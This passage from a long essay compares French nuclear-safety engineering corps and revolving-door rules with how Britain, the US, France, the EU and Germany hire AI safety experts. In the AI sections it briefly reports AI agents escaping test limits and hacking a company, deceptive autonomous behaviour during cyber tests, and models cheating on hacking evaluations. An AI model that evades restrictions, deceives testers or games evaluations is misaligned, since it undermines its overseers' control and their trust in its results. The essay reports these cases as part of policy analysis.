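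The government created the institute, the IRSN, in 2002 by merging the CEA's safety institute with the successor to Pellerin's service. The law of 13 June 2006 then turned the ministry's safety service into the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), an independent authority that could make binding decisions. World Nuclear News' *France's new safety authority begins work* reported that Lacoste stayed in charge. EDF's chairman welcomed the new authority because he thought it would help the industry grow.

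The authority grew stricter, but not immediately. Mangeon and Pallez see the bigger change after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when the authority used its binding powers more and spoke more openly about problems. In the autumn of 2016, 21 of France's 58 reactors had to stop for checks on suspect parts, despite fears of electricity shortages that winter. The ministry of 1978 would probably not have required this.

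Lacoste, who led much of this change, was himself a member of the corps, so someone with a shared background can still be a tough regulator. His background seems to have mattered less than whom he answered to and whether he could publish what he found. One case cannot settle this, because public opinion changed at the same time and a less determined head might have made less use of the same powers.

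### Did a shared background help?

The people in the small world of nuclear safety could talk to each other easily because they shared a scientific education, which helped when the facts were uncertain. In the early decades, nobody knew exactly how steel or control cables would age under radiation. Messulam writes that neither the regulator nor the operator could settle such questions from existing data or by deduction. They had to agree on how to test and monitor the parts. An outsider would have needed years to join that discussion.

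Rolina (2010), in *Prescrire la sureté, négocier l'expertise*, provides the best evidence on how frank these discussions were. He followed three IRSN safety reviews from start to finish between March 2005 and September 2006, attending more than forty meetings and conducting more than eighty interviews. The reviews covered an experimental reactor, a series of incidents in a research laboratory, and how EDF managed the skills of its power station staff.

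The operators had real influence over the reviews. In the reactor review, the operator refused to let the IRSN's specialist interview operating staff. EDF kept its personnel policy out of the skills review. Operators also negotiated the wording of recommendations and how long they had to carry them out, eighteen months in one case.

But the experts did challenge the operators. When an operator's file on the reactor was incomplete, a head of department at the IRSN warned that the limits on its nuclear material might have to be much lower. The operator then produced a fuller risk analysis. In the skills review, EDF objected that a recommendation about cancelled training courses would be costly and that the experts had not investigated the matter. The experts defended the recommendation before the Permanent Group, which kept it with minor changes, and the safety authority later made it a formal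 demand.

Rolina compared these observations with the theory of regulatory capture, in which a company persuades its regulator to relax the rules until the regulator becomes its advocate. He concluded that the theory fitted poorly because the two sides argued so hard. EDF also learned from the reviews that it was managing the skills of some of its supervisory staff less well than it had thought.

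This is good evidence that regular contact can coexist with serious criticism, but weaker evidence about the effect of shared training. The IRSN specialists in these reviews studied how people and organisations behave, and the nuclear industry recruited such specialists mainly from ergonomics, so they were not typical members of a technical corps. Rolina also worked as a consultant to the IRSN, although he criticises it in his account. An expert who argues hard over details may still share the operator's basic assumptions, as the French dam engineers did before Bouzey.

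### The merger of 2025

For more than two decades, the IRSN analysed nuclear safety questions and the nuclear safety authority made the decisions. In 2018 the authority told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that it had about 500 staff and could draw on 500 full-time experts from the IRSN.

In February 2023 the government proposed to merge the two. Daniel Salmon, a Green senator who opposed the merger, referred the plan to the national commission that protects the independence of expertise on health and the environment (Salmon, 2023, *Alerte sur le projet de fusion*). The Assemblée nationale rejected the merger that March, but parliament approved it in a law of 21 May 2024. The merged body, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), began work on 1 January 2025.

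Supporters had some good arguments. A report from parliament's technology assessment office, published by the Assemblée nationale, treated technical dialogue as a guarantee of smooth, high-quality checks, though it also called for preserving the experts' independence. A single body can also respond faster in an emergency. *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (Bois, 2025) explains that the ASNR assesses how serious an accident is, checks the operator's response and advises the government on protecting the public.

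The main objection to the merger is that it makes disagreements harder to see. While the institute and the authority were separate, outsiders could compare the experts' published opinion with the authority's decision and ask about any differences. If the two now settle their differences internally, the public may see only the result. The ASNR can reduce this risk by publishing its experts' opinions separately, before it decides.

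Critics also worry about the purpose of the reform. The full title of the 2024 law, as given on the ASNR's website, refers to "the challenge of revitalizing the nuclear industry". Lorino asks whether cost and speed will now come before safety, and what will happen to twenty years of growing openness to the public. At a parliamentary hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, one speaker called the examination of reactor applications a collective effort at "de-risking" that would give the operator more certainty. Telling a company early what the authority is likely to reject is sensible, but the authority may find it harder to turn down an application it has helped to shape.

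The authority still stands outside the ministries and the CEA, so the merger did not bring back the system of 1973. ASNR's *The essentials of the French Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection* (2026) lists independence and impartiality first among the authority's principles. In *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (June 2026), ASNR, a national committee on nuclear transparency (HCTISN) and an association of local information committees (ANCCLI) praised the law of 2006 as the foundation of a French model of transparency and independence. Such statements are weak evidence, since the authority was describing itself. A better test will be whether it again stops reactors when the country needs the electricity.

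### Pantouflage

The French call a senior official's move to a private firm *pantouflage*, from *pantoufle*, meaning "slipper". *Pantoufle* is also the term for the sum that those who leave state service early must repay.

*Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé*, published in May 2025 by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, gives the most detailed recent figures on how many members of each corps were working in the private sector at the end of 2023.

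| Corps | Members | In the private sector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 913 | 264 | 29% |
| Ponts, eaux et forêts | 2,790 | 339 | 12.1% |
| Armaments | 779 | 82 | 10.5% |
| Statisticians (INSEE) | 747 | 55 | 7.4% |
| Finance inspectors, for comparison | 184 | 49 | 27% |

The Corps des Mines made up about 17 per cent of the members of the four technical corps but 36 per cent of those in private jobs. The finance inspectors, who are not engineers, had almost as high a share, so technical training cannot be the whole explanation. Both corps are small and prestigious and deal with large companies.

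Higher pay is one reason to leave for the private sector. In 2023 the best-paid 1 per cent of private employees earned more than €9,600 a month after deductions, compared with more than €6,720 in the public service. The auditors add that members of the senior corps can return to their corps at any time after a private job, which makes leaving less risky. About 45 per cent of the mining engineers who went into the private sector have later returned to public work.

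The hope of working for a firm can influence an official even without a secret promise of a job. Knowing that the firm hires people it finds reasonable may be enough. That hope could also make an official stricter, because a firm might prefer to hire an inspector who is good at finding faults. The figures do not record whether people joined firms they had overseen, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

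They also miss many of the important job moves in nuclear power. EDF and the CEA were state bodies for most of the period when the ministry regulated them, so an engineer could go from inspecting reactors to running them without taking a private job.

### The rules on leaving

French criminal law forbids officials to join a firm within three years of supervising it, signing contracts with it or advising on its affairs. Since 1991 the state has also reviewed some moves in advance. A law of 6 August 2019 gave the most sensitive cases to the Haute autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), an independent public ethics authority, which must review moves by people in about 15,000 of the most exposed posts. The employer decides on moves by all other officials.

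The reviewer first asks whether the new job could break the criminal law, then whether it could harm the independence or neutrality of the public service. In 2023, 7 per cent of the authority's opinions were refusals and 77 per cent were approvals with conditions, such as a ban on contacting the official's old department. Each ministry that the Cour des comptes examined had fewer than ten refusals from 2020 to 2023.

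Officials often drop a plan after talking to their employer or an ethics adviser, so a low refusal rate does not prove that the reviews are lax. The system is weaker after approval. The auditors found that checks on whether people kept to their conditions were haphazard and penalties very rare. If more than three-quarters of approvals and refusals depend on conditions that hardly anyone checks, the system relies mostly on the honesty of the people who leave.

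The 2019 reviews also cover people who join the public service from private firms. The nuclear authority, ASN, has further rules. It reports that by 2022 about sixty people there, including its commissioners and management committee, had to declare their interests publicly.

Stricter rules on leaving can have drawbacks. After five years on leave for a private job, civil servants must now return for at least eighteen months if they want to extend their leave. The finance inspectors called this a "major irritant" that could lead more people to resign. The old *pantoufle* is a weak deterrent because employers increasingly offer to pay it for graduates of the écoles normales supérieures, who made up 191 of the 234 people who owed it in 2022.

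The state sometimes wants its engineers to gain private-sector experience. Since 2017 the armaments corps has sent about ten engineers a year to outside organisations, mainly in industry, for two or three years to learn skills they cannot acquire in the defence procurement agency. These postings accounted for eight of the corps's 17 moves to the private sector in 2023. They have an advantage over ordinary *pantouflage* because the state chooses the posting and expects the engineer back.

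### Reforming the technical corps

French governments have reorganised the technical corps several times since 2009, mostly to simplify careers and broaden recruitment. In 2009 the Corps des Mines absorbed the telecommunications engineers. In a 2011 reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the minister described the result as a small corps of scientifically trained leaders who would work in both regulation and industrial development. The government thus presented the combination of regulating and promoting industry as a strength.

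In the same year, Daniel Canépa and Jean-Martin Folz delivered a report to the prime minister on the future of the state's engineers. CAIA, the armaments engineers' association, still treated it as the main reference seven years later. The report grouped senior officials with scientific training into three streams, including one for industry and the economy and one for regional development.

The next large review came after France created a single corps of state administrators for senior generalists in 2021. The government had to decide whether the engineers should join it, form a single corps of their own or keep their separate corps. *Ce que recommande la mission sur les grands corps techniques de l'État* (2022) reports that the official mission weighed all three options and did not choose one.

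The mission did propose changes to recruitment and careers, which appear in the French government's *Réforme de la haute fonction publique* (2022). It recommended managing engineers by field of competence and replacing separate routes for particular schools with one outside competition open to all graduate engineers. It also wanted more recruits with doctorates and a new route for engineers with at least seven years' experience. Another proposal would have limited either sex to two-thirds of recruits.

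The decree of August 2025, which took effect on 1 December, kept the four corps separate and let Polytechnique students continue to enter by rank, alongside the newer routes. It also set up a joint college under the prime minister and the civil service minister, according to the Ministère de l'action publique. The college brings together one representative from each corps and senior ministry officials. It adds up their recruitment needs, keeps pay policy consistent and proposes how promotions should work. The ministries still manage the engineers' careers.

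These reforms may gradually reduce the influence of a few schools, and members of a more varied corps are less likely to share the same assumptions. The reforms do little about the conflict between regulating an industry and promoting it. Engineers must change posts to be promoted, which broadens their experience but could move the same person from one role to the other. The common rules on promotion do not require a gap between the two.

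### Does the corps protect its members or the state?

Critics argue that the corps favours its own members. The Senate report *L'oligarchie administrative dans la République* makes the charge in its title and asks whether officials really acquire new skills in private firms. *Portes tournantes*, by the campaign group Observatoire des multinationales, studied people who moved between the public and private sectors and found that 78 per cent of the cases were moves from public to private. These cases show which way people moved, but not how many officials stayed in the public sector or whether anyone's decisions changed.

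There is also a democratic objection, even if every engineer is honest. If the same group proposes a programme, assesses its safety and advises the minister, voters have no independent account of the choice. Picon writes that French engineers inherited from the monarchy a belief that their authority came from institutions rather than popular opinion, and that the French people were never consulted on nuclear policy. But he does not think that engineers simply replaced politicians. Their long association with the country's rulers gave them a political culture that many American technocrats lacked.

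Defenders reply that the state cannot control an industry it does not understand. The *Rapport d'activité 2021-2023* of the defence ministry's general council for armaments (CGARM) argues that engineers who can deal confidently with industry allow political leaders to decide independently. The history of nuclear safety partly supports this. In the 1970s the safety service depended on EDF and the CEA because it had so few experts of its own, and a rule against hiring their former staff would have made it even weaker.

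The corps also lets able engineers move to new posts without leaving state service, which a regulator may find hard to offer. In a recruitment leaflet, Mines Paris (2024) promises early responsibility and expects the corps's engineers to be "transformers" rather than managers. This may attract ambitious people, but it suits those who want to build things more than it suits safety inspectors, who succeed when no accidents happen.

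The size of the corps suggests a limit to the defenders' case. In 2018 the nuclear authority could call on about 1,000 people, including the institute's experts, while the entire Corps des Mines had 913 members at the end of 2023, more than a quarter of them in private jobs. Most of the expertise in nuclear safety must have come from outside the corps. The state can build scarce competence by employing specialists directly, and the corps is more useful as a source of leaders than of expertise.

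Leaders can still bring conflicts of interest with them. Pierre-Marie Abadie, the ASNR's first president, had previously run Andra, the national agency for radioactive waste, which the ASNR regulates. In written answers to parliament, he promised to leave all discussions and decisions about Andra as an operator to the other four commissioners. Recusal works well for a tie to one organisation, but it would not help if all five commissioners had learned the same assumption at the same school, because none of them would know to stand aside.

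## How do governments employ and train AI safety experts now?

Governments that want to understand advanced AI have mostly employed specialists directly, as the French state did to strengthen its nuclear regulator, but without forming a corps. They hire researchers who trained elsewhere and often employ them for only a few years. In Britain and the United States, these researchers have depended on AI companies to let them test new models. The European Union has given its officials a legal right to demand access.

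### Hiring at the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute began as a government taskforce and took its present form around the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in 2023. It does research and has no regulatory role. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the government described the institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. In mid-2026 the institute reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its researchers studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems in about two years.

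Many of the AI Security Institute's staff come from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Two other research leaders had between them run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute's technical staff also include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, its June 2026 advert for a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when observed. When hiring research scientists, the institute treats earlier mentoring in a privately run programme such as MATS as a useful sign. It therefore relies partly on training that the state does not provide.

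The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes how the institute hires for technical posts. Candidates send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews. The institute adapts this process to each post, and applicants do not sit a common state examination.

It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. Security vetting, which some posts require, is a tighter limit. The ordinary levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from abroad can start on much of the work but may have to wait years for the most sensitive posts.

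### What the institute pays

The AI Security Institute pays its researchers outside the civil service's usual scale for digital staff, adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers who could work on the control of future AI agents, gives the rates for August 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
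| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level the allowance almost doubles the salary, but it does not count towards the pension. The employer contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at level 7. If the allowance counted too, the contribution would be about £42,000.

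Base salaries were lower in the June advert, but the totals were the same. When the base salary at level 7 rose by £3,080, the allowance fell by the same amount, so a new recruit gained only about £890 a year in pension contributions. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated advert, has still lower base salaries but the same totals for the junior levels. The institute therefore seems to have left its overall offer unchanged for some time.

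*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government, but notes that it pays less than the private sector. Its budget is probably not the main reason. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum salary, their pay and pensions would cost about £16.7 million a year, a quarter of the institute's funding. Computing, grants and other staff take up some of the rest, but the government could probably pay its scarcest specialists more if it were willing to accept a wider gap between their pay and that of other civil servants.

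Other publicly funded researchers earn much less. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post in a government programme on AI security at £45,505 to £51,465. The top of that range is £13,500 below the lowest offer at the AI Security Institute.

### How long people stay

According to the cyber security advert, recruits should be able to join for at least 24 months. This is an expectation, whereas French state engineers are bound to serve for eight years. Some people join on secondment and remain employed by their old employer.

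An institute with 100 researchers would have to replace 50 a year if each stayed exactly two years, and 12 or 13 a year if each stayed eight. Short stays have some value in a field that changes this quickly, because new arrivals know how the companies currently work. But each researcher who leaves takes away knowledge of the institute's own tests.

Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief scientist in June 2026, but by November its careers page listed him as the former chief scientist. That September, Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. These two senior departures are weak evidence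 about how long ordinary researchers stay.

Britain has its own version of *pantouflage*. Matt Clifford, another former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calling this a clear conflict of interest and asking whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal.

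### Testing with the companies' consent

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it depends on the goodwill of the leading developers, and that this arrangement has come under threat. Developers have reason to cooperate, because the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But a company can withdraw if it dislikes the results, so the institute has some reason to avoid offending it.

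Ministers have been reluctant to turn the institute into a regulator. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That is reasonable for a medical or financial product, but it does little about risks that come from the underlying model.

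Pressure for a law grew after several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got around their restrictions. In July, for example, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah asked in her letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a second committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British regulation. These included the lack of statutory powers for access to models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of a power to stop dangerous work.

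In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to disband the institute's parent department. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, or three generations of advanced models. He wanted assurances that the institute would keep up its momentum.

### A test of hacking ability

The AI Security Institute's test of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, shows what a state body can do when a company cooperates. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute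 reports that both OpenAI models solved the hardest of these, called Zero Energy.

Zero Energy imitates a larger company's network. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its designers considered likely threats, had the security reviewed, and did not deliberately plant a way in. The models therefore had to find an unintended weakness and exploit it without human help.

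GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference from the earlier model.

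The attack was easier than a real one because the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result measures what the model can do, but it is much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could get it to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

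This is good evidence that the institute is technically competent. It built a realistic network, and its test clearly distinguished one generation of models from the next. It could also get advice from a national security agency, which a private tester would find hard to arrange. But it needed OpenAI to supply models with their safeguards off, and it had not yet run the test on models from other companies.

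The institute also misjudged how fast the models would improve. It had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). A test that a model always passes cannot show whether the next model is better, except perhaps by its speed or cost. The institute will therefore have to keep building harder tests, which is difficult if the people who built the last one leave after two years.

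State testers also have to control the models they test. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute described unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber tests that involved GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. It called this the clearest real-world case of autonomy and deception it had seen without specific prompting. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so they had not escaped. Its testing method was common, but it left outsiders exposed to the models' mistakes.

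Models can also pass tests by cheating, so a tester who only counts successes could overrate them. In July the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. This is one reason for governments to employ people who can examine how a model did a task, instead of relying on a score from the company that made it.

### The American center

The US government created an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in late 2023. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. It also relied on companies' consent to test their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

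CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute share some of the work. In 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models, according to the British institute. Working together lets each government check the other's methods, but if both institutes rely on the same tests, they may make the same mistakes.

The American institute has recruited from similar places, and people have also left it for AI companies. Paul Christiano, whom it appointed as head of AI safety in 2024, had worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. These prominent cases do not show where most of the staff went.

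Federal rules limit what the center can pay. The general federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 a year in 2025, about the same as the British institute's maximum. American agencies can borrow people from universities and some non-profit organisations for two years at a time, normally up to four years in total. This brings in specialists who would not give up an academic career, but they have to return to their home institutions afterwards.

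### France uses the agencies it already had

France announced its Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) in January 2025. It has no separate legal existence. Instead, it coordinates four bodies that already employed experts:

- ANSSI, the national cyber security agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais, which tests and certifies products
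- PEReN, a small team of data scientists who help French regulators

The general secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for businesses jointly steer the institute. This arrangement let France start quickly because it did not have to recruit new staff. It also means the experts answer to their own agencies, which have other work for them.

Inria's permanent researchers are civil servants, while agencies such as ANSSI hire many specialists on contract. French law generally allows contracts of up to three years at a time, and after six years any renewal normally has to be permanent. A specialist can therefore stay for a whole career without having entered through a *grande école* or a corps.

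Inria has also started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, which will study the safety and reliability of increasingly complex systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) places it within France 2030, the state's investment plan. At recent exchange rates, the whole sum is less than a fifth of what the British institute receives in one year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to France, because the British money funds an entire institute while the French money is additional funding for research.

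ANSSI trains its existing staff through research. Its *Les enjeux de la recherche* explains that the agency's technical teams spend a significant part of their time on research and on following new developments, so that they can quickly judge new weaknesses. Some employees also take doctorates. Vincent Diemunsch, who works in the agency's laboratory for networks and protocols, began one in 2022 on a communication protocol used in electricity and water systems. With supervisors from Inria, he built a formal model of the protocol and found five possible attacks on it. They reported these to the organisation responsible for the protocol, which then corrected the flaws.

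Diemunsch's subject was ordinary cyber security, but the method would suit AI safety. It gives the agency an expert trained on one of its own problems and gives the public a safer system. But the method is slow, because a doctorate takes several years and AI models may change several times before it is finished.

La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (August 2026) reported that ANSSI was receiving many requests to assess products containing AI and had issued a tender for an outside review of how it planned to carry out future evaluations. Asking outsiders to criticise a method before using it widely is sensible, especially for an agency whose experts work closely together, and doesn't show that the method was poor. But the state can benefit from the review only if its own staff know enough to choose a good reviewer and judge the advice.

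### The European Union has stronger powers

The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024 to apply the EU's AI Act. In 2025 the Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff. That figure includes lawyers, economists and policy officials, so it is not comparable with the British institute's 100 technical staff.

The office recruited its first technology specialists as contract agents, who can generally work for the Commission for no more than six years. They normally have to be EU citizens, which excludes many of the people the British institute can hire, including most American and British researchers.

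The AI Act lets the Commission request documents from companies that develop general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company has followed the law, or if there are signs of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

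The Commission needs experts who know what to look for when it uses its right of access to models. The Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf and provides for a scientific panel that can warn the office about risks. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including ways to test for dangerous abilities. Contractors can fill gaps quickly, but the office needs enough expertise of its own to notice when their work is weak. Britain has the opposite problem, because its institute has a strong technical staff but no power to demand access to models.

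### Germany divides the work

Germany was not among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, although the EU was. Germany has relied mainly on existing authorities. The government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, as the main supervisor under the AI Act. The Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, the federal cyber security office, studies attacks on AI systems and how to prevent them.

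Germany's role is modest partly because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, so German authorities deal mostly with products that use AI. They still need experts for that, since a faulty system for screening job applicants can do harm even if the model underneath is sound. But Germany will have to depend on the Commission, or on friendly governments, for much of what it knows about the most advanced models.

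### Paying for study in return for service

The institutes mostly compete for people who already have the skills they need. The British institute offers its staff five days a year for learning, along with stipends and money for conferences. These benefits help staff keep their skills current but will not produce new specialists. A government that wants more experts has to pay for longer training.

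The most ambitious recent proposal was the US Digital Service Academy, which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in March 2021. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The academy would have been an accredited university modelled on the military academies. Students would have paid no tuition but owed the government five years of work as civil servants.

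In 2022 Congress authorised scholarships instead of founding the academy. They were for students of AI at existing universities who agreed to work for the government afterwards. This was cheaper and faster than building a campus, and it let students learn from established researchers, but it gave the government less control over what the students learned and fewer chances to build a common outlook among them.

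The scholarships followed an older scheme for cyber security, CyberCorps, which dates from around 2000. It pays tuition and a stipend, and graduates have to work in government for as long as they received support. The National Science Foundation has since combined the two subjects under the name CyberAICorps. This is the closest current American equivalent to France's pay for student engineers, although the required service is much shorter.

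CyberCorps also shows that this kind of bargain puts students at risk if the government stops hiring. Graduates have to find their own government posts, generally within 18 months, or their scholarships turn into loans. When the federal government froze hiring in 2025, some graduates lost job offers and others could not find a suitable post, leaving them facing large debts. Students who hear about this may reasonably hesitate to sign up. France's student engineers run less risk because they already belong to the state service while they study.

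The US Tech Force recruits people who already have the skills for the job. The federal personnel office announced it in December 2025 and planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, to work in federal agencies for two years. It expected to pay most of them between $150,000 and $200,000 a year. They would work on software, data and AI, so only some of their projects were likely to involve AI safety.

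About 25 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, agreed to support the programme. They could offer training, lend experienced managers to the government and consider participants for jobs when their two years ended. That makes public service more attractive to young engineers who do not want to leave industry for good. But an engineer may have to advise the government on whether to buy products from a company he or she hopes to join. Agencies will also lose many of the engineers they have trained just as those engineers become most useful.

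## Would the conditions behind the corps hold for AI safety?

The French and Prussian state engineers worked in favourable conditions. The state commissioned most of the works they designed or reviewed, and they could see the plans and calculations they had to judge. The knowledge they needed changed slowly enough for schools to teach it, and their posts carried prestige and security. A government that copied the schools and examinations without these conditions might gain much less.

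### Private companies commission the systems

This condition does not hold for AI. Companies decide which models to build, pay for them and own the results, and a government is one customer among many. The French telephone administration could correct its choice of exchange within months because it controlled so much of the market. No government seems to have that kind of control over an AI company.

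The condition never held completely in France either. A private company paid for Navier's bridge over the Seine, and the Corps des Mines inspected other people's boilers. A corps for AI safety would be closer to the boiler inspectors than to the road builders. Its members would judge systems they had not designed, so they would rarely have to review a colleague's work. However, the government that employed them might still be promoting the industry.

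Perronet's students learned much of their trade on the state's own building sites. A state that builds no advanced models has no similar place to send its trainees, so they would have to practise on freely available models, which are usually less capable, or inside the companies that build advanced ones.

A state can control AI systems it does not commission, for example by requiring audits or licensing developers, but it needs a law to do so. The corps often needed no such law because the state was the client.

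### How fast does the knowledge change?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research its model Claude was doing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way to show the public how far AI is building its own successors. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's share of the work on a six-level scale.

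By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

Since the company's own model did the rating, the 26 per cent could easily be too high or too low. The rise is more convincing than the level, because a steady bias would have affected both figures. An outside assessment points the same way, though less dramatically. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when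 METR included other companies' models.

Anthropic's two figures are six months apart, and a degree takes three years, so a school that taught today's tests and tools would probably turn out graduates who knew obsolete ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists education systems and evaluation methods among the things struggling to keep up with AI.

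Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give some reason to expect more gradual change. They also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so determine how fast society changes. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify, where it has advanced fast, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

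Anthropic's figures don't contradict this, since they describe work that people still supervise inside one company. But if AI soon does most AI research, a school's first graduates may arrive too late to inform the decisions they were trained for. If Kapoor and colleagues are right instead, governments will need people for years to investigate messy cases that no benchmark covers, and much of what those people study, such as how a hospital or a bank uses AI, will change only as fast as those institutions do.

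The condition therefore seems to hold for the foundations of AI safety but not for its current techniques. Statistics, the design of experiments, computer security and the law on evidence will probably still be useful in ten years, but a test of whether a particular model can hack a network may be useless within a year. France dealt with a milder version of this problem by teaching general science at Polytechnique and practical building afterwards. Stable knowledge also carried a risk, because a school can teach the same mistake to a whole profession, as French dam engineers found at Bouzey.

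### Would a government post carry prestige and security?

France could let Polytechnique students choose a corps in order of class rank because many of the best wanted a state career. Governments cannot assume the same of AI researchers. Mahmood (2026) blames the American government's difficulty in recruiting them on pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell investments, and also describes the jobs as low in prestige. He wrote the brief, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration.

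The rules on officials' investments may matter more for AI than for most fields. Young AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, which can be hard to sell before the company is listed. A researcher who took a government post might have to give up a large sum as well as accept a lower salary. Dropping the rules would be worse, since an official who owned shares in a developer would profit from a favourable report about it.

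Even so, government work on AI safety can carry prestige. Former employees of the leading companies have joined the British institute for less than they could earn elsewhere, which suggests that interesting work and influence can partly make up for lower pay. Job security is weaker, because many of the posts are short and governments keep reorganising the departments around them. But it is also the condition that a government can most easily create, since it can offer permanent posts and keep them open when ministers change, whereas it cannot stop AI from changing.

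### Can the state's experts see what they judge?

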